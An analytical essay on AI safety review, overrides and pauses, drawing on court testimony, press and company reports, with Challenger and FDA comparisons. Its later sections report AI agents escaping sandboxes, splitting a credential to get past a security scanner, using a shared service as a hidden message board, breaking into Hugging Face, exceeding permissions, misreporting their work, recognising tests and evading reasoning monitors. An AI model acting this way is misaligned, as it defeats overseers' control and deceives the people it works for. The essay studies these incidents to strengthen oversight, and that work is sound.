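Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In a 2023 response to the British government, Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

But Microsoft had already deployed a version of GPT-4 to users in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this in court in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected that the company needed strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, and processes it knew people reliably followed.

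Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Campbell was a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owned a rival. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. Other evidence supports her account of the test. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai collected public signs of it from late 2022. When The New York Times reported the missing review in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version before the board's review.

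The test bypassed the board, which had not objected because nobody had asked it. The test seems to have done little harm, and the board might well have agreed to a small trial if Microsoft had asked. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed review by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had brought it up at the meeting.

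A second incident involved the same kind of review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati testified under oath, but her testimony concerns a private conversation and doesn't establish that the model was released without a review.

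Requiring written reasons and expiry dates does not prevent a bypass, because the people responsible never fill in the form. A company could instead recognize an exemption from review only if the lawyer or officer who grants it signs it and sends the reviewers a copy. Murati could then have asked to see the document instead of having to decide whether to believe her chief executive. A company could also build a technical lock into the system that serves its customers, similar to OpenAI's Control Room, which already blocks research jobs that lack an approved safety case. When two companies share a review, both would need the lock, because the company running the product may not be the one that developed the model. In India, for example, Microsoft ran the search engine.

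### Testing against a launch date

OpenAI released the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

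In the report, an OpenAI representative defended the company, saying that in April he had warned Murati and other leaders about the tight schedule and that they had agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed its tests for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, then new, that it would have little time to study the results.

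The fallback was a good idea that other companies should copy. Reviewers find it much easier to refuse a model if the launch event can go ahead without it. But a fallback helps only if the tests find the problem in time. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, reported that an analysis done after the launch had found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI had rated persuasion "medium" in the scorecard it published in August 2024, which was within the limit for release. Nobody outside the company can settle which of these conflicting accounts is right.

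The pressure seems to have continued. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI now gave testers days where it had once given them months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some of the company's researchers said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI says it needs automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and occasional slower, deeper studies to check those tests. Faster testing is an improvement if the tests are equally good, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months.

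According to a third-hand account that Constantin relays, time pressure also led executives to reject two employees' warning about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

A company can keep launch deadlines from cutting reviews short by setting a minimum review period, perhaps ten working days, that starts when reviewers receive the final version of the model. If the project team delivers late, the launch moves back by the same number of days. An executive could still shorten the period, but only by issuing an override under her own name.

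### Challenger and the six waivers

The decision to launch Challenger, which the presidential commission reconstructed from documents and testimony, has a far fuller public record than any AI case. On the evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rubber seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the engineers were inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to recommend launching.

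The engineers' evidence was weak as they presented it. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest previous flight, but also on one at 75°F (24°C), so the managers could reasonably doubt that cold was the cause. Before Challenger launched, at 36°F (2°C), nobody had included the undamaged flights in the comparison. The commission later did, and found signs of heat damage after only 4 of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but after all three colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that those three would all be among the seven damaged launches is about 2%.

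When Thiokol overruled its engineers, a vice-president, Joe Kilminster, signed a one-page fax that gave reasons, called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. The fax did not mention that the engineers disagreed, so anyone higher up who read it would have thought that Thiokol was united.

An older set of overrides did at least as much damage. In the summer of 1985, after a seal had eroded badly, NASA made the problem a launch constraint, so no shuttle could fly until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable, although the seals had not improved.

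In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers largely followed NASA's rules, and that both they and the engineers had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal. She questions the common account that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, safeguards against repeated exceptions are needed as much when managers are honest as when they are not. A rule that a third waiver of the same requirement must go to the board would have alerted NASA's leaders to the seals months before the accident.

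### Elevidys: an override in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes many of its internal disagreements, including one over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease mostly affects boys, who usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens and later die of it. Elevidys's maker, Sarepta, sought approval on the evidence that patients' muscles produced a shortened form of the protein they lack. The FDA's reviewers recommended refusing because they didn't think Sarepta had shown that this protein was likely to help patients. In a randomised trial of 41 boys, the treated group had not done significantly better than the placebo group.

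Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the reviewers in June 2023. He pointed to better results among the four- and five-year-olds in the trial. There were only 16 of these boys, and researchers who search a failed trial for a subgroup that did well will often find one by chance. But Marks approved the therapy only for that age group, made the approval depend on a larger trial already under way, and published his reasons next to the reviewers'.

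The results of that trial came out in October 2023. Among 125 boys, the treated group scored 0.65 points better on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The treated boys did somewhat better on secondary measures, such as how fast they could stand up. The reviewers again recommended refusal, and two of Marks's most senior officials agreed. In June 2024 Marks overruled them all. He relied on the secondary measures and extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

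In 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In November that year, the FDA withdrew its approval of the drug for patients who cannot walk and added its strongest type of warning for the remaining patients. Marks had left the agency in April, so other officials made that decision.

The reviewers' main objection was that the therapy hadn't been shown to work, and the deaths don't prove them right about that. The FDA has kept the approval for patients who can still walk. In January 2025, Sarepta reported that treated boys were doing better than similar untreated boys from outside the trial, although such comparisons are less reliable than randomised ones. It is still uncertain whether Elevidys helps the boys Marks first approved it for.

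The clearer fault was in the procedure, because the same official decided what the result meant when the test that could show the 2023 approval was mistaken missed its main target. He may have judged the secondary measures correctly, but he had already said publicly that the therapy probably worked. An executive who overrules her reviewers should write down beforehand which result would make her reverse the decision, and someone else should judge whether it has occurred.

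### Reviewers can be wrong, and delay has victims

Defenders of overrides make two good points. Reviewers get blamed for the harm they allow but seldom for the benefits they delay, so they may be too cautious. Waiting can also hurt people who never appear in an accident report, such as a boy who loses the ability to walk while a regulator asks for another trial.

These points matter most in the case of Elevidys. Muscle lost to Duchenne doesn't grow back, so if the therapy works, refusing it in 2023 would have permanently harmed some children. The argument for approval was weaker in 2024, when a larger trial had missed its main target and the patients to be added included a group in which Sarepta had little evidence of benefit. Withdrawing approval also can't undo the treatment for patients who have already had their single dose, and the antibodies they develop may rule out a better gene therapy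 later.

In the other cases, a delay would have harmed few people or no one. ChatGPT's users already had a working version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and OpenAI could have spent another week investigating what the testers had noticed. Launching the original GPT-4o a week later would mainly have lost the company some publicity. NASA could have waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger. In each case, the decision-makers weighed a doubtful warning against a definite deadline, when they should have considered how much harm missing the deadline would do to anyone.

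The reviewers' evidence was also poor in most of these cases. OpenAI's testers had a feeling, and Thiokol's engineers had an incomplete chart. Someone who overruled every warning based on such evidence would often be right, so it matters how quickly the evidence could be improved. Thiokol could have added the undamaged flights to the chart in an hour or two, and OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy in days. Marks had only a few months to wait for the larger trial's first results, but even those did not settle the matter.

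None of this shows how often reviewers are right, because overrides that end well rarely become public. NASA's launch of Discovery in 2006, over two senior objections, is an exception. A company could learn more from its own decisions if the reviewer and the executive each wrote down how likely they thought serious trouble was. Suppose a chief executive overrules her reviewers on 25 minor matters over several years, and each time she puts the chance of trouble at 2% and they put it at 20%. If 4 of the 25 go wrong, the reviewers' estimate was much closer. If the true rate were 2%, four or more would go wrong in only about one in 700 such series.

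## Pauses in training and internal use: the record

Pauses are more likely than overrides to become public, because a pause suggests that a company takes safety seriously and companies have little reason to publicise an override. The best-documented pauses all took place in 2026 at OpenAI or Anthropic. Nearly everything known about them comes from the company that paused, often weeks after it had resumed work.

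### A model that kept looking for a way out

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. It often tried to work around restrictions that would usually have made earlier models stop.

In one internal test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a problem also set in a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, got out and posted its work. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise.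 The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. Before restoring access, it turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement seems generous in one case, where the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine if the command had not timed out.

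Staff regained limited access several weeks before the announcement. OpenAI didn't give the dates of the pause, name the person who ordered it or cite any outside check. The GitHub posting is public, though. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. Leaking a training trick harms nobody, but a pause would have been equally unable to undo the leak of a stolen password.

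OpenAI presents the episode as a success for limited, closely watched deployment. That is mostly fair, since few people had access and the company stopped before any publicly known serious harm occurred. But OpenAI didn't apply the lesson widely enough. While it was improving its monitoring of long sessions, it was running cybersecurity evaluations without comparable monitoring, and those evaluations led to a much worse incident.

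### The Hugging Face incident and the chances to stop it

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to solve the tasks in a hacking test called ExploitGym, and thought Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together give this timeline:

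| Date | What happened | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No reported halt |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
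| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service; responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Responders took the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI had blocked the known route and removed exposed credentials | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access through a different flaw and rebuilt the message board | Evaluations continued |
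| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Evaluations continued |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the test completely and restricted its research systems |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI traced other versions of the model | It shut them down in stages |

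The first chance to stop came more than six weeks before the attack, in late May, when the models were still in training. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible. That model had also tried more often to probe its surroundings for answers, and training had reinforced this behaviour. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had trained while the first one existed. A halt in May might therefore have prevented the model from learning the habit, as well as closing one route to the internet. But the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

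The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents were using the service as a message board and to move across the network. OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons. One plausible explanation is that signs of hacking don't look alarming during a hacking test. Staff running such a test need to know in advance which targets are part of it, so that they can stop the run as soon as an agent attacks anything else.

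The interruption from 5 to 7 July was itself a short halt, and its restart condition was too narrow. Engineers repaired the flaw they had found and limited what agents could ask the service to do, but nobody had to explain why agents from supposedly separate tests had worked together to take over the service. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way out.

The halt that finally lasted came too late to prevent any of the known damage at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July came six days after the main intrusion ended. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that day. The halt did protect OpenAI, and perhaps other companies the agents might have attacked next.

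Stopping the test took about a day, but finding every version of the model took much longer, and until that was done OpenAI couldn't be sure it had stopped using the model. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model (OpenAI, 2026). The next day staff shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

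OpenAI hasn't said who ordered each of these steps. In August it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which suggests that the staff on duty in June and July weren't sure who had that authority. The intrusion is well confirmed. Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same stolen credentials in their investigations, the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate report on the agents' behaviour. Outsiders have to rely more on OpenAI's own account of what it stopped and when.

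### The two-week pause in July and August

Besides shutting down ExploitGym, OpenAI on 20 July temporarily shut down the service that ran the sandboxes for training and stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

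Around the same time, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August, after the pause had ended. It gave no exact dates, but the pause probably fell in late July and early August. Before and after resuming, the company isolated its sandboxes more strictly, attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more training runs.

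Some RL training continued during this period. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the chips assigned to RL experiments with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August were used to test the new safety and security measures. The rest were presumably used for other work, but an outsider can't tell whether that work fell outside the pause because the models weren't intended for release, because it met the new standards, or because it happened before or after the two weeks.

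OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer than the two-week pause. The run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the company connected its models to the attack. OpenAI described this hold separately, which made clear that ending the pause didn't mean returning to its original plans.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. That is true only if the earlier suspension of internal use doesn't count. It also leaves out the evaluations that stopped for two days in early July, when the immediate problem was a compromised service. Companies can make their record look better or worse by choosing what to call a pause, so counting pauses alone is a poor way to compare them.

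Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building ways to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but gave no figures for either.

### The restrictions on Astra

The next halt followed preliminary evidence on 7 August that OpenAI's model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI required all work with Astra to move to more secure research environments and paused any work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of these workloads were still paused. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

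This is close to how a safety framework is supposed to work, because reviewers found a dangerous ability and work stopped before anyone reported harm from the released model. The Safety Advisory Group judges capability thresholds under OpenAI's framework, so it may have made the crucial finding. OpenAI hasn't said whether the group also proposed the restrictions. The Hugging Face incident probably made the decision easier. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, saying researchers were worried because the problem seemed "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought.

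OpenAI also published figures on where the computing power freed by the halt went, which companies rarely do. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages also imply that total computing power fell by only about 2%. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restrictions, they lost 59.2. Other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3 units. This was a 17.2% increase, so they must have started with about 50.3 / 0.172 ≈ 293 units. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384.

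OpenAI thinks researchers found other uses for the chips they could no longer use for Astra, and staff told the company the same. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the halt. If it was meant to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments, moving the chips to weaker models did no harm. It also made the halt less disruptive, which will make such halts easier for reviewers to obtain. But if the halt was meant to slow the company's progress while safety research caught up, a 2% reduction achieved very little. A halt meant to slow progress has to limit total computing power, or at least specify what the released chips may be used for.

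OpenAI lifted the restrictions one workload at a time, so the halt has no single end date. OpenAI is the only source for how much work stopped.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work than the earlier ones. It followed an incident in which a research model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff let the training run continue for about two and a half hours after the first alert. The company then stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

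Press accounts differ on the cause and the date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, links the pause to several incidents from the summer. In one, agents collecting data from the US Department of Education found developer keys, codes that give software access to a service. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The link is understandable because OpenAI disclosed these incidents on Friday 25 September and announced the pause hours later.

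OpenAI's later statement on the resumption points to the internet access instead. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and the rest of the work a few days later. If so, the company-wide pause lasted less than 11 days.

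OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To find out which safeguards it needed, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated from each other. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and barred internet access during frontier training.

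This was a better restart test than the one in July, because OpenAI looked for new escape routes as well as repairing the one it knew about. But in the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI claimed only that agents had no way of getting online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. Agents could still have had routes that took some effort, or that a monitor would detect. Restarting with some known weaknesses is reasonable if the monitors are good and someone acts on their alerts, but in September OpenAI's staff had failed to act promptly on an alert.

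The work also had a benefit outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI found a way for attackers to exploit Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. They have since done so.

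OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI therefore decided for itself that the systems were safe enough to restart, and it hasn't named the person who made the decision. It expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

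### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers from 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It also paused its riskier RL training environments for several weeks. On 30 July it announced that staff reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. If so, OpenAI's openness helped to stop risky work at Anthropic, but only after Claude had broken into the three organisations.

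On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused again, postponing pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He presented it as a way to meet higher standards for alignment and protection against theft.

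Smaller research projects are continuing. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued, but doesn't identify the model or give the test results. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he and his colleagues weren't satisfied with their progress by January.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes several changes Anthropic is making during the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If even a few of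 those flaws could have helped someone steal the model's weights, Anthropic had a specific reason to wait, and there is little difference between calling the delay a precaution and calling it a response to a problem.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic was well placed to absorb the delay. It had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, and it limited the pause's effects by letting smaller projects continue. Maintaining the pause will be harder if the security work is still unfinished in January and a rival has just released a better model.

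A delay before training begins is also the easiest kind to confuse with an ordinary schedule change. Anthropic may not have had the staff, data or chips ready in November anyway. METR's evaluators, who have employee-level access, could probably find out whether it did and report what they found. They could also check in January whether the company had met the standard that justified the delay or had just stopped waiting.

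Anthropic will also experiment with a shorter and more regular pause. When a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, staff would wait 14 days before using it to help build more powerful successors, so that researchers could examine it first. Because the delay is the default, nobody has to argue that a particular model is dangerous to get one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work, at least four times as long as Anthropic's. The gap is consistent with his view that a company loses too much by slowing down alone. However, 14 days may be too short to find problems that appear only when a model works for weeks.

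Google and Meta had similar incidents. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, and that Google disclosed this on 18 September after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its Muse models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. KTVU mentions no pause in either case, but Google or Meta may have paused without announcing it, especially since Google kept its incident quiet for months.

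### What prompted the pauses

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model | The model got around its restrictions | Internal use of that model | Not stated; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity evaluations, July | Agents took over and crashed an internal service | Evaluations that used the service | About two days |
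| OpenAI: response to Hugging Face | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | ExploitGym, then all work with one family of models | No restart reported |
| OpenAI: RL training, July and August | The Hugging Face incident | RL on the latest models intended for release; separately, the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI: Astra, 7 August | Evidence that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | Varied by workload |
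| OpenAI: September | A model in training reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days by OpenAI's count |
| Anthropic: July and August | Probably OpenAI's disclosure and a review of its own tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations; riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| Anthropic: next frontier model | A higher safety standard; no incident, according to the company | Pretraining | At least six weeks |

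Most of these pauses came after an incident, and the company's leadership appears to have decided on the broader ones. Responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July and began stopping evaluations on 19 July, so junior or technical staff could evidently act once they saw damage. But none of the public accounts describes a safety reviewer stopping a training run against the wishes of the people in charge. The restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's delay to pretraining are the clearest examples of stopping before an incident, and both came after the attack on Hugging Face had shown the risk.

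The public record probably makes reviewers look less effective than they are. If a reviewer delays a small run for a day because a test looks bad, and the team fixes the problem, nobody has a reason to announce it. Pauses after an incident are harder to hide, because another company has suffered damage and may already be talking to the press. OpenAI's decision on 27 June also became public only because it turned out badly, so we can't infer from it how often staff let suspicious work continue. It does show that two weeks before the attack, people with the relevant evidence thought they had no need to stop.

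## Releases delayed, withheld or withdrawn: the record

A halted release is harder to hide than a halted training run, because customers notice when an expected model doesn't arrive. A halted release can have four outcomes.

- **Refused:** the company decides not to release the model at all.
- **Postponed:** the same model comes out later.
- **Restricted:** the model comes out, but the company excludes some users or blocks some uses.
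- **Reversed:** the company withdraws a model it has already released, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

One model can be delayed, withheld or withdrawn at different times. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company withheld a model or only delayed it if the company soon releases something similar under a new name, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

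OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the Journal's account of the tests. The model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking the user's permission, and it relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI called this deceptive behaviour and found more of it than in the model's predecessor. OpenAI hasn't published how often any of this happened, or what rate it would have accepted.

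The model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Suppose a user asks a model to update a clinic's booking page, and the model finds it can't access the database. A lazy model stops there, but a persistent one may look for a password in someone else's files, because training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles and it doesn't distinguish a technical obstacle from a limit on its permissions. If it then reports only that it has updated the page, the clinic won't know to change the password, so the omission compounds the harm of the unauthorized access.

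### Who objected and who decided

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* and Siasat report that researchers raised the safety concerns, while Mint credits the company's safety team. None of the three reports names a researcher or says whether anyone argued for launching. OpenAI hasn't said who made the final decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) took part. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't show that Jain had the power to make it.

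The decision probably didn't come from a capability threshold either, because the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra concerned how the model behaved on ordinary tasks, not what it was able to do. After the embarrassing GPT-4o affair, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour of this kind could block a launch, and this may be the first public case where it has. If so, that rule has stopped more releases than the thresholds in OpenAI's main safety policy.

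OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't said whether employees kept using the model after September. It also hasn't said whether the model passed the alignment test introduced with GPT-6 Astra, which a model must pass before staff may use it (*Safety overview*, 2026).

### Independent reactions and the question of timing

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision, but several wanted evidence beyond the company's own account. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford calls it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short, but wants independent oversight of how they decide. He also warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying cause.

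Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds it odd that anyone debates the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison illustrates the principle well, but brakes have an agreed standard and an outside inspector. Baronchelli also notes that OpenAI hasn't released enough information to judge how likely this model was to cause harm.

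Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield is more sceptical. He calls the decision a small step and says the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change he sees. He wants governments to set enforceable limits.

Sceptics can point to the timing. Siasat notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Sam Altman was to open OpenAI's developer conference on the same day, and he had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down. Holding back a model made those calls look sincere. It also cost OpenAI fairly little, because its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for only 25 days.

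But OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since the Journal published the story first. A company looking for good publicity would probably also prefer to give a reason other than that its newest model misled users about its work. The evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate leak, but it fits an ordinary safety decision at least as well. Even if OpenAI welcomed the publicity, the October launch plan suggests that it would have released the model on schedule if the test results had been better.

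### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI appears to have released a close relative of the model that week, at the developer conference on 29 September. This was GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol later replaced the version released at that conference, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Sol improved on GPT-6.1 Sol. The shared version number doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol had the same faults, because companies can train models of the same generation quite differently.

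The day after it withheld a model for exceeding its permissions, OpenAI (2026) introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and added a section about them to that model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. These agents depend heavily on the model respecting its permissions. OpenAI had some basis for trusting GPT-6 Astra, which is older than the withheld model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, by tampering with software that other systems rely on. Both results can be true, since a model may behave well on routine coding and badly in a hacking exercise.

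OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had been planned for October, so users waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the shelved model with more training or a separate one. If it is the same model, OpenAI in effect postponed the release and gave it a new version number.

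The new model has one fault that resembles the reason for the refusal. According to the system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both 6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In the booking example, a model might report that the page was finished without mentioning that the database had refused access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. Early users also complained about the model's communication, according to 极客公园.

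GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra at reporting its work, and leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than inventing a result. But readers can't tell whether it is better, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing the withheld model's scores, its replacement's scores and the pass mark. Without those figures, the company could lower its standard between September and November without anyone outside noticing.

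GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings are reasons to trust good test results less and to take Barez's warning more seriously.

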